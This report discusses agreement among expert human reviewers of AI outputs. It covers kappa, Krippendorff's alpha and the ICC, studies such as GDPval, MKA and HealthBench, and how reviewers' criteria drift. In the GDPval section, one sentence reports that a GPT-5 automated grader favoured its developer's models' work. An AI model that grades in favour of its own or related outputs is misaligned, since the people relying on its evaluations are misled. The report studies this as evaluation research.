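Studies of raters' professional roles address a different question from studies of their age, gender, ethnicity or country, though the two are sometimes cited together. The DICES dataset, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues released in 2023, is a well-known early example of the demographic kind. It contains many people's safety ratings of the same chatbot conversations, along with demographic information about the raters. Earlier datasets often reduced such ratings to a single label, but DICES keeps the individual ratings, so researchers can see where a majority verdict hides disagreement between groups.

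Rastogi, Teh and colleagues extended this approach to AI-generated images in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025). They found that demographic groups differed in what they saw as harmful, and that these differences depended on context.

These raters were judging whether something was unsafe or harmful, and reasonable people can disagree about that even when they have noticed the same things. Whether a summary left out a phone call, by contrast, is a matter of fact. Demographic studies therefore help to decide whose judgement should count when an output might offend or frighten people, but they do not show that a demographically varied panel would find more missing phone calls. Similarly, the calculation about handlers and lawyers does not show that reviewers from four departments will represent the bank's customers.

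The two kinds of difference can also be hard to tell apart within one study. In Szymanski and colleagues' comparison of criteria, all five dietitians were women, while two of the five lay users in nutrition were men. The dietitians' thresholds for sugar and fibre surely came from their training, but the study is too small to separate the effects of role and gender on softer criteria such as tone.

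NIST also treats the two separately. In its Playbook, it recommends consulting domain experts and, under another item, asks that evaluations involving human subjects represent the relevant population. The bank could meet the first recommendation by consulting a lawyer and still not know how an elderly, recently widowed customer would react to its letters.

### Who can change the decision?

A panel may include the right people and still achieve nothing. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss, Awomolo and Forlano, 2022), which NIST lists among its references, argues that organisations can use participation for show, or take people's work without giving them real influence. It calls this "participation-washing".

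In the bank example, suppose two handlers and two lawyers review the summaries, but the development team ignores the lawyers because their comments arrive late and are hard to turn into changes. The team then acts only on the faults that the two handlers find, which are 75% of the practical ones and 10% of the legal ones, or about 42% of the total if there are equally many of each. Four handlers would have found 56%, so the bank would have done better to replace the lawyers with two more handlers. It might also mistakenly believe that the lawyers' review had covered the legal risk.

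The objection is persuasive against consultation that nobody acts on, but it doesn't show that participation is pointless. The effect depends largely on who can change the decision. The lawyer's presence has a practical effect if she can delay a release until someone has answered her in writing, but it may not if she can only fill in a form. The US banking agencies similarly count influence as part of effective challenge.

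NIST suggests that organisations evaluate whether their testing process gives people incentives to identify risks, and how well their feedback mechanisms incorporate outsiders' contributions. The bank could start by counting how many of the lawyer's objections led to a change in the past year. If she raised forty and none led to a change, all of them may have been wrong, but someone should be able to explain why.

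## How far do qualified reviewers agree about the same output?

The usability evaluators each listed problems from scratch, so their lists could differ in many ways. Reviewers who accept or reject the same summary answer a single question, and an organisation can count how often they agree. Published figures for agreement among qualified reviewers range from almost perfect to not much better than chance, partly because studies use measures that look alike but mean different things.

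### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a complaints handler and the compliance officer at the invented bank separately read the same 100 summaries and accept or reject each one.

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler accepts | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Handler rejects | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The handler and the officer give the same verdict on 88 of the 100 summaries, a raw agreement of 88%. But two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the summaries. The handler accepts 90% of the summaries and the officer 92%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% and both reject 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8%, so they would agree on 83.6% by chance.

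Cohen's kappa measures how far two reviewers get from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27.

The low figure reflects how rarely the reviewers rejected the same summary. Of the 15 summaries that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only three. Calculating agreement separately for each verdict shows this difference between acceptances and rejections. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, a review of how clinicians read fetal heart traces, describes this option. The calculation doubles the number of summaries on which both reviewers gave a verdict and divides by the total number of times the two reviewers gave it. Agreement is 93% (170/182) for acceptances and 33% (6/18) for rejections.

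Kappa also depends on how common faults are. Suppose two reviewers each independently reject 80% of faulty summaries and 5% of sound ones. These rates are the same in every row below.

| Share of summaries with a fault | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 |

As faults become rarer, the reviewers agree more often but kappa falls, because most of their rejections are then false alarms and each reviewer wrongly rejects different summaries. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers are bad at the job. It is still a reason for the bank not to rely on one person's rejection, because when 1% of summaries are faulty, only about one rejection in seven is correct.

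The effect can be extreme. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.027. On five other items, all eight raters gave the same answer for every extract, so kappa could not be calculated.

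Researchers often describe kappa values with bands that Landis and Koch suggested: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, and "substantial" up to 0.80. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* applies these bands to surgeons' readings of shoulder injuries but describes the bands as arbitrary. In the table above, kappa for the same two reviewers falls from moderate to slight, although the reviewers themselves have not changed. *Assessing human–nature connection* reports both raw agreement and kappa, because critics consider raw agreement too generous and kappa too harsh. The bank could also keep the four counts, so that anyone can calculate either measure.

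### Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

The chance figure is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the scores at random among the outputs. For the 100 summaries, alpha also comes to about 0.27. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of reviewers, even when some scores are missing. It can also count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. One common version squares the difference between scores, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Weighted kappa also weights disagreements by size, but is for two reviewers.

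The choice of agreement statistic matters even on a short scale. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. On groundedness, the raters were unanimous on 89.7% of the items, and alpha was 0.894. Fleiss' kappa was lower because it treats scores of 1 and 2 as a complete disagreement.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) also suits scores on a scale. Scores vary because some summaries are better than others, because some reviewers are stricter than others, and because of everything else, such as a reviewer's particular dislike of one summary. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the summaries:

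ICC for one reviewer = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(reviewers) + V(error)].

If these variances are 4, 1 and 3, the ICC is 4/8, or 0.5. For the average score of a panel of k people, the reviewers' variance and the error are both divided by k, because averaging partly cancels out differences in strictness and individual slips. With four reviewers, the ICC of the average is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, although the reviewers agree with one another no better than before.

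A reader therefore needs to know whether a report gives the ICC for one reviewer or for the average of several. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) reports expert ratings of students, rather than AI, in simulated counselling conversations. For student teachers talking to parents, the ICC was 0.53 for one expert and 0.82 for the average of four. In two of the three collections, pairs of experts gave exactly the same score only 42% to 47% of the time, which is less agreement than the 0.82 might suggest. If the bank has one handler on each complaint, it needs the one-reviewer figure. *How Far Are We?* (2026), which had experts mark solutions to mathematical modelling problems, uses that figure because it is more cautious and closer to how evaluation usually happens.

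Studies repeatedly find an ICC of about 0.5 for a single reviewer. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), it was 0.49 to 0.55 for people scoring AI interpretations of what someone had said. Agreement can be far lower on matters of taste. When readers chose between paired AI stories in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the average ICC was 0.08 for a single reader and only 0.33 for the averaged judgements of seven.

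Some versions of the ICC also ignore differences in strictness. If the lawyer always scores two points below the handler, they rank the summaries identically although their scores never match. A consistency ICC would be perfect, but an absolute-agreement ICC would be lower. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports a milder case. Its raters ranked the consultations more consistently than they matched one another's scores, and their one-rater absolute-agreement ICC was 0.57. Such differences in strictness hardly matter if the bank wants to know which of two versions is better, but they matter a lot if it rejects every summary that scores below 6.

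### Reviewers can agree and both be wrong

Suppose ten of 100 summaries are faulty. Four give the wrong fee, and six leave out a phone call that the customer mentions on the second page of her letter. Two handlers check the fees carefully but read only the first page of each letter. Both reject the four summaries with wrong fees and accept the other 96. Raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but each handler has missed six of the ten faulty summaries.

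Disagreement is firmer evidence than agreement, at least where a question has a right answer. If two reviewers give opposite verdicts on whether a summary omits a material fact, one of them must be wrong. The 12 disputed summaries in the first example therefore mean that at least 12 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, an average error rate of at least 6% for the handler and the officer. The rate could be much higher, because both could be wrong about many of the 88 summaries they agreed on.

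Reviewers may reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons. At a bank, a complaint handler might reject a summary because it leaves out a phone call, while a lawyer rejects it because a sentence admits liability. The bank would record this as agreement, although each reviewer missed the fault the other found.

### Experts comparing whole pieces of work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had professionals compare AI systems' work with a human expert's on the same task. The 220 tasks came from 44 occupations and called for products such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. Graders from the relevant occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

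Average agreement between graders was 71%, on a measure that gives partial credit. Each pair of verdicts scored 1 if they matched, 0 if one grader preferred the AI's work and the other preferred the human's, and 0.5 if only one grader called a tie. The share of identical verdicts could therefore be lower than 71%.

Very different patterns of judgement can produce the same agreement rate. If a tie counts as half an agreement, two graders who match on seven comparisons out of ten and contradict each other on three have an agreement rate of 70%. The rate is also 70% if they match on four and only one of them declares a tie on each of the other six. The second pair gives the same verdict less than half the time but never picks opposite winners.

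The measure also does not correct for chance agreement. Graders who picked a winner at random and never declared a tie would score 50%, and graders who picked at random among the three verdicts would score about 56%. The experts' 71% is therefore less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Graders agreed most about the weaker AI models, whose work they could more easily tell from a professional's. Some of that agreement may also be chance. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the researchers' cost analysis, beat the human's work 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked the human's work at random 87.5% of the time would agree in 78% of comparisons.

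The researchers also took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad its work was. The most common answer was "acceptable but subpar", and about 23% of the ratings put GPT-5's work ahead of the human's, which suggests that many of the original decisions were close. The graders were often choosing between two usable documents, and they considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, since some models have recognisable habits and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

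Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader from GPT-5. By the same formula, it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Measured from a floor of 50%, the grader's agreement was only about three-quarters of the experts'. It agreed with them less on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for automated grading, and they still recommend human experts as graders.

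### Experts marking one criterion at a time

A team at Google DeepMind applied the same agreement formula to a different kind of review and got 99.8%. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 professional tasks involving drawings, charts, scans and other visual material. Each task has its own rubric, with 71 criteria on average. Each criterion states exactly what to look for, such as a particular value and how far the answer may differ from it.

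In the agreement study, three domain experts separately graded one AI output for each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced it. They marked every criterion pass or fail and wrote down their reasons. All three gave the same verdict on 99.7% of the criteria, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.996. The experts marked about a third of the criteria as fails, and chance agreement was only about 58%, so the high agreement cannot be explained by faults being rare.

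All three experts agreed on 99.7% of the criteria, which is so high that the result would be more convincing if another team repeated it. If each expert independently made a mistake on one criterion in a hundred, all three would agree on about 97%. Agreement on 99.7% implies that each made a mistake on about one in a thousand, which is remarkable for people working through long checklists. The researchers also kept only criteria that the rubric weighted medium or high, and removed some redundant checks that the work had passed. Experts might disagree more about minor points of formatting.

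Singh and colleagues attribute the agreement to the criteria being objective, which surely explains most of it. But one expert wrote each rubric and another reviewed it, so the three graders were agreeing on whether the work met that expert's requirements. They might have written quite different requirements themselves, as the dietitians and lay users did in Szymanski and colleagues' comparison.

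The MKA team's automated grader agreed with the experts on 96.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.91. It erred towards leniency, passing 7.1% of the criteria that most of the experts had failed and failing 2.1% of those that most had passed.

Pass-or-fail criteria do not guarantee such results. In HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians mark whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each made up of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. Two physicians graded nearly every case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

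Raw agreement was therefore about 77.5%, higher than in GDPval. But the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance alone. These figures give a rough kappa of a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas also quote the original HealthBench paper as finding 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. The 77.5% figure falls outside that range, perhaps because the range is a different measure. It is close to the 0.57 to 0.73 they give for physicians' macro F1, a score that weights the "met" and "not met" verdicts equally even when one is rare.

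### Checking facts against a source, and judging empathy

The bank's reviewers compare a summary with a letter. The closest parallel is a small study by Work, Bentley and Schlegel, *Human Alignment on Evaluating LLMs for Literature Review Extraction*, presented at a conference in November 2025. A language model extracted 72 pieces of data from abstracts of medical papers, including the condition, the population and the value of a measurement. Three reviewers independently checked whether each item was correct by comparing it with the abstract. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.204.

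They disagreed most about descriptions of the population, apparently because they differed on how much detail a correct description needed. The bank can expect the same disagreement over what counts as a material fact in a complaint. They also disagreed substantially about the type of measure, which is more surprising because it looks like a straightforward classification.

Work and colleagues do not report the raw percentage agreement for the 72 items. If the model was nearly always right, kappa could be low even though the reviewers usually agreed. All three researchers work for Reliant AI, which sells such software, although a finding that people struggle to check it is unlikely to help sales.

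Experts can agree reasonably well about empathy, although it seems a less promising subject for agreement than data extraction. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. People wrote the supportive replies, so this too is evidence about reviewers and not about AI outputs. Three communication specialists, all co-authors of the paper, separately answered 21 questions about the replies. Each question applied to 50 of the conversations.

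Weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Alpha for all three experts ranged from 0.29 to 0.78, with a median of 0.55. The same three people agreed well on some questions and badly on others. This is the most useful part of the result, and an organisation that reported only the medians would hide it.

### Why the figures differ so much

Agreement depends heavily on the question reviewers are asked. For two of their questions, Kumar and colleagues had the same experts rate the same 50 conversations on the same three-point scale. One question asked whether the reply tries to explore the other person's experiences and feelings, and the three pairs of experts reached kappas of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.84. The other asked whether the reply communicates an understanding of them, and the kappas were 0.26, 0.29 and 0.62. A reader can point to a question in the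 reply that explores somebody's feelings, but judging whether the reply shows understanding takes more interpretation.

Essay markers also agree more on some criteria than on others. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays by students and language models. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reader's scores was 0.62 for organisation, while agreement on creativity was low even for the average of all three readers' scores. The bank should therefore expect reviewers to agree more on "Does the summary mention every occasion on which the customer contacted us?" than on "Is this summary fair to the customer?"

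More specific criteria also seem to help, though the evidence is less direct. MKA and HealthBench both use experts and pass-or-fail verdicts. Each MKA criterion is written for one task and states the expected answer, whereas HealthBench's physicians applied 34 shared criteria to thousands of conversations. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap in agreement between MKA (99.8%) and HealthBench (77.5%), though the subject and the reviewers also differed. Within HealthBench, wording that called for a value judgement was associated with more disagreement but accounted for only about 1% of it. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases with either problem and 13% of cases with neither.

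An agreement figure can change with the range of quality in the sample, even if the reviewers judge exactly as before. In the earlier ICC example, the summaries contributed a variance of 4 and everything else a variance of 4, giving an ICC of 0.5. If the bank removes the very good and very bad summaries, so that the summaries' variance falls to 1, the ICC drops to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports an overall alpha of 0.76 for four raters who scored how far AI models recognised a user's growing delusions. For four models that never got past the lowest stage, alpha fell below zero, although the raters agreed most on these models.

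Reviewers also disagree more about borderline outputs. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on those in between. Part of this pattern comes from the method, which used the same verdicts to measure both an answer's quality and the physicians' agreement. A stricter version of the analysis explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. But they cite a similar pattern among pathologists reading breast biopsies, where agreement fell from 75% to 48% for borderline cases. As AI systems stop making obvious mistakes, more of what reviewers see will be borderline, so the bank's agreement figures could get worse because its assistant has improved.

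Training probably raises agreement, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Kumar and colleagues gave their experts only a brief overview of the questions and therefore consider their figures a cautious lower limit. Communication researchers normally practise together until they reach a minimum level of agreement. In an earlier study that Kumar and colleagues cite, trained raters using another scheme for empathic communication reached an alpha of 0.73, but they answered different questions about different conversations.

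Finally, agreement figures mean little unless the reviewers worked independently. Suppose the compliance officer can see the handler's verdicts on the 100 summaries and copies them half the time. The expected number of disagreements falls from 12 to 6, so raw agreement rises to 94% and kappa rises from 0.27 to about 0.65, although neither reviewer has noticed anything new. The experts in GDPval, MKA, the empathy study and the data-extraction study all graded separately. At the bank, a second handler who can see the first handler's tick when opening a case is not judging independently.

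The table groups the main results by measure. Figures for different measures are not comparable, and even those for the same measure come from different tasks.

| Measure | Source | What reviewers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, with half credit for a tie against a preference | Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better | 71% |
| Raw agreement, pass or fail | Singh and colleagues | Whether AI work meets a specific criterion | 99.8% |
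| Share of cases without a dispute | Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether an AI health answer meets a shared criterion | 77.5% |
| Raw agreement, identical score | Hallmen and André | A student's counselling conversation | 42% to 47% |
| Fleiss' kappa | Singh and colleagues | Whether AI work meets a specific criterion | 0.996 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Work and colleagues | Whether extracted data are correct | 0.20 |
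| Weighted kappa, pairs of reviewers | Kumar and colleagues | Empathy in people's replies | 0.11 to 0.84, median 0.58 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Kumar and colleagues | Empathy in people's replies | 0.29 to 0.78, median 0.55 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | *Unjamming Deferrals* | Groundedness of a chatbot's answers | 0.89 |
| ICC, one reviewer | Hallmen and André | A student teacher's conversation with a parent | 0.53 |
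| ICC, average of four reviewers | Hallmen and André | A student teacher's conversation with a parent | 0.82 |

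## Why do qualified reviewers disagree?

The handler and the compliance officer gave opposite verdicts on 12 of their 100 summaries. Their kappa of 0.27 measures how much they agreed, but the right response depends on why they disagreed. A break helps if a reviewer was tired, and rewriting the rubric helps if it was vague. Neither helps if they disagree about what the bank owes a customer who has lost her job.

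### Four causes, and a test for each

A dispute can come from a slip, an unclear rubric, missing information or different professional standards.

| Cause | Example at the bank | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The handler skims the second page of a letter and accepts a summary that omits the phone call. | Give her the same case some weeks later without her first verdict. A slip will usually disappear. |
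| Unclear rubric | The rubric asks for "all material facts". The handler counts the phone call as material, but the product manager counts only facts about fees. | Ask both what the criterion means, reword it, and try it on fresh summaries. |
| Missing information | The officer can open the call record, while the lawyer has only the letter. | Give both of them the whole file and see whether they still disagree. |
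| Different professional standards | The lawyer rejects "the bank ignored her call" because it sounds like an admission. The handler accepts it because it is what happened. | With a clear question and the whole file, ask each for a rule, and check whether it predicts their verdicts on new cases. |

One test is rarely enough to establish why reviewers disagree. If a reviewer gives the same verdict when asked again, that rules out a slip but none of the other causes. A lawyer who never sees the call record, for example, will repeat her verdict every time. The bank should also be slow to conclude that its reviewers have different standards, because reviewers would rather give that explanation than admit they skipped a page.

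The HealthBench physicians disagreed more often when information was missing or wording was ambiguous, but those problems did not explain all their disputes.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide disagreement differently. In *Noise* (2021), they use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements of the same problem, and they distinguish three components:

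- Level noise comes from reviewers who are harsher or more lenient overall. The lawyer scores every summary two points below the handler.
- Pattern noise comes from reviewers who weigh cases differently. The lawyer is harsh on summaries that mention fault, and the handler is harsh on those that omit hardship, although their averages are the same.
- Occasion noise comes from one reviewer who judges the same case differently at different times, perhaps because she is tired or has just read a very bad summary.

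Their best-known evidence comes from an insurance company. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman recalls that the company constructed realistic, routine cases of financial firms seeking insurance against fraud, and about 50 specialist underwriters priced them. (Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives the number as 48 and the year as 2015.) For any two underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their prices by the average of the two. Prices of £8,000 and £14,000, for example, differ by £6,000 and average £11,000, so the difference is about 55%.

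That was also the median result for the underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. The median difference between claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, was 43%. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

The claims adjusters are the closer match for the bank's handlers, who also decide what a customer receives. But a money amount leaves far more room for variation than a choice between accepting and rejecting a summary, so the bank can't use the 43% as an estimate for its own handlers. It also can't tell from these percentages which kind of noise caused the differences. Two underwriters may differ by 55% because one always charges more, distrusts this type of firm, or had a bad morning.

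Repeated ratings can separate the components. For scores on a scale, if the three vary independently,

V(noise) = V(level) + V(pattern) + V(occasion).

In the earlier intraclass correlation (ICC) example, the reviewers' overall strictness contributed a variance of 1, and everything else apart from the summaries contributed 3. If each reviewer scores each summary only once, the bank cannot split that 3 into occasion noise and stable pattern noise. To do so, it needs the same reviewers to score the same summaries again some weeks later, without seeing their first scores. Half the average squared difference between a reviewer's two scores for the same summary estimates the occasion noise. If that average is 2, occasion noise accounts for 1 of the 3 and stable pattern noise for the other 2.

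The bank will underestimate occasion noise if reviewers remember their first scores. It will overestimate the noise if everyone has become stricter between rounds, so it should also compare the two rounds' average scores.

Having reviewers rate the same output again mainly identifies slips, which make a reviewer's ratings vary from one occasion to the next (occasion noise). An unclear rubric, a missing file and a professional principle can all produce the same stable pattern of disagreement, so the bank needs the other tests to tell them apart.

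### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI responses

A study of AI responses to people with mental-health problems shows how hard it is to establish why reviewers disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote messages from imaginary users who described problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations or heavy drinking for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 of them.

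Three certified psychiatrists, with four, eight and 13 years of clinical experience, scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Two criteria covered the severity and likelihood of harm. The others were correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical encouragement, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response explained the AI's limits and when to seek professional help. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the rubric and practising, then scored independently without knowing which model had written each response.

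The three psychiatrists agreed poorly with one another. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. Even for the average of all three, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.56.

Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). However, the detailed results show a slightly larger deviation for hallucinations than for suicide (0.602 against 0.598), so psychosis was also among the most disputed subjects. The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably not due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

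The experts disagreed much more about boundaries. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A's average score was 3.8, and C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4. This pattern is too regular to be the result of careless mistakes.

Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. C had given a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. C thought this reminder was essential because an AI cannot know how isolated a user is or whom they can turn to. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

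The psychiatrists also described different general priorities. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B asked whether the response would lead the person to seek help, because a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat and never try again. C stressed that the same words could suit one cultural community and be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate but incompatible clinical frameworks. They doubt that more discussion would help, because reaching agreement would require someone to abandon a defensible position.

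The interviews make this explanation persuasive for boundaries, but the rubric may also have contributed to the disagreement. It describes a score of 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires both a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A response that recommends a doctor, gives no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C could mark it down for the missing disclaimer and A could reward the referral, and both would have some support from the rubric. Separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer and the referral would have distinguished what the response contained from the dispute about which of the two matters.

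Jafari and colleagues also interpret the harm scores in a way that conflicts with their published rubric, in which a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C gave the highest average on both harm criteria (4.73 and 4.78), but they take this to show that C saw the *most* harm and use it as evidence of a single coherent outlook. By the rubric, C was the strictest of the three on boundaries and empathy and the most lenient on harm, which may still be a considered position but is not the one they describe.

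The low ICCs are also partly due to the responses being similar. Each of the three psychiatrists had an average harm score between 3.9 and 4.8, and C gave almost every response a 2 for boundaries, which leaves few differences for reviewers to agree about. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, and Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, others scored low. But alpha would be about −0.5 if three reviewers each gave every response the same score and their scores differed from one another's. C's nearly constant scores could therefore explain much of the negative figure.

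Each psychiatrist scored each response once, so the study cannot measure occasion noise. It also included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Jafari and colleagues call it an existence proof, and it does show that trained experts can spend 90 minutes on a shared rubric and still apply consistently different standards. The bank might find something similar if its compliance officer rejected every summary that did not mention whether the customer was vulnerable, while the handlers rejected only those that left out an actual sign of vulnerability.

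### Can experts describe their own standards?

An organisation might hope to settle such differences by asking reviewers to write down their standards. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written standards help a language model reproduce an expert's scores. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored AI-generated business proposals on six criteria, such as technical validity and innovativeness. They later completed a questionnaire about their background, their criteria, and the reasons for their scores on some example proposals.

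The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, reproduce each expert's scores. They used plain instructions, a few scored examples, fine-tuning (further training on that expert's scores) and model editing, which makes small, targeted changes inside the model.

With plain instructions, the model matched between 2% and 34% of scores, depending on the expert. Fine-tuning raised the range to 22–46%. With model editing, adding an expert's stated criteria to the background information surprisingly lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for only one. When the researchers added the experts' reasons as well, accuracy was again lower for seven experts than with background information alone.

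Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. They also point out that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. The same doubt applies to the psychiatrists' interviews. Another possibility is that model editing, which researchers mostly use to change single facts, is a poor way to teach a model a set of rules. The bank could run a more direct test by giving one handler's written criteria to another and checking whether the second handler reaches the same verdicts.

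Accuracy also varied by criterion, averaging 36% for technical validity, 34% for market size and 33% for specificity, but 10% or less for competitive advantage, the need for the product, and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues explain that judging the first three depends mainly on the text of the proposal, and judging the last three mainly on outside knowledge and values. Market size fits this explanation poorly, and they had earlier listed it among the subjective criteria.

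The lowest figures may reflect the model more than the experts. Accuracy for innovativeness was 4%, lower than random scoring would achieve on any scale of 20 points or fewer, so the model was probably scoring consistently too high or too low. In any case, the study measures how well a model imitates each expert, not how far the experts agree with one another.

Its evidence on occasion noise is more direct. About three months later, experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, while 25% had fallen by one point and 37.5% had risen by one. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores, and as few as eight could produce these percentages. The rescoring shows that experts can contradict themselves, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they do.

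### Criteria drift

A reviewer may change her mind because she has seen more outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen. A language model had extracted named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked its outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen used their marks to select automatic checks.

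The nine reviewers worked out their criteria by marking outputs, which they already needed criteria to do. Five wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to accept outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two also twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

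Drift can come from learning, as when a handler doesn't think to require that summaries separate the customer's claims from established facts until she sees one that mixes them up. But the proper-noun example looks more like lowering the standard to suit the system. If nearly every summary omits the dates of phone calls, a handler who rejected the first ten may have stopped noticing the omission by the fiftieth.

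Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle people's criteria, and they compare this to the way courts keep refining standards as new cases arrive. Their study was too short to show this, since participants marked outputs for ten minutes at most. The participants were also all developers, who may have had less settled standards for tweets than a lawyer has for admissions of liability.

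Later work has mostly supported this observation. In Szymanski and colleagues' comparison of criteria, dietitians and maths teachers also changed their lists after reading AI answers. One dietitian prohibited the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them, which is surely an improvement. The dietitians had written no criteria about making answers understandable beforehand, but they added an average of 4.2 afterwards. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are useful refinement or overfitting, meaning that the criteria suit the answers people happened to see but not later ones. The study can't settle this because nobody spent the extra fifteen minutes thinking without seeing answers, so some of the new criteria may reflect the extra time.

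Experience with a rubric doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria without necessarily becoming more accurate. They often confused one criterion with another, and in one case they seemed to value length and apparent effort above factual accuracy. Software designers have begun to expect reviewers' criteria to shift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool that derives criteria from the outputs people have scored, on the assumption that people cannot fully specify them in advance.

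Reviewers who start with the same standard can drift apart. Two handlers may agree on Monday, review different queues, and disagree by Friday because one queue contained much worse summaries. The bank can check for this by giving both handlers the same ten summaries at the start and end of the week. If they agree the first time but not the second, their standards have moved apart.

### Is disagreement an error or information?

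Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein want organisations to measure noise and reduce it. Two customers with the same complaint should not receive different compensation only because different handlers happened to be free. The errors do not cancel out, because a customer who receives £100 too little gains nothing when another receives £100 too much.

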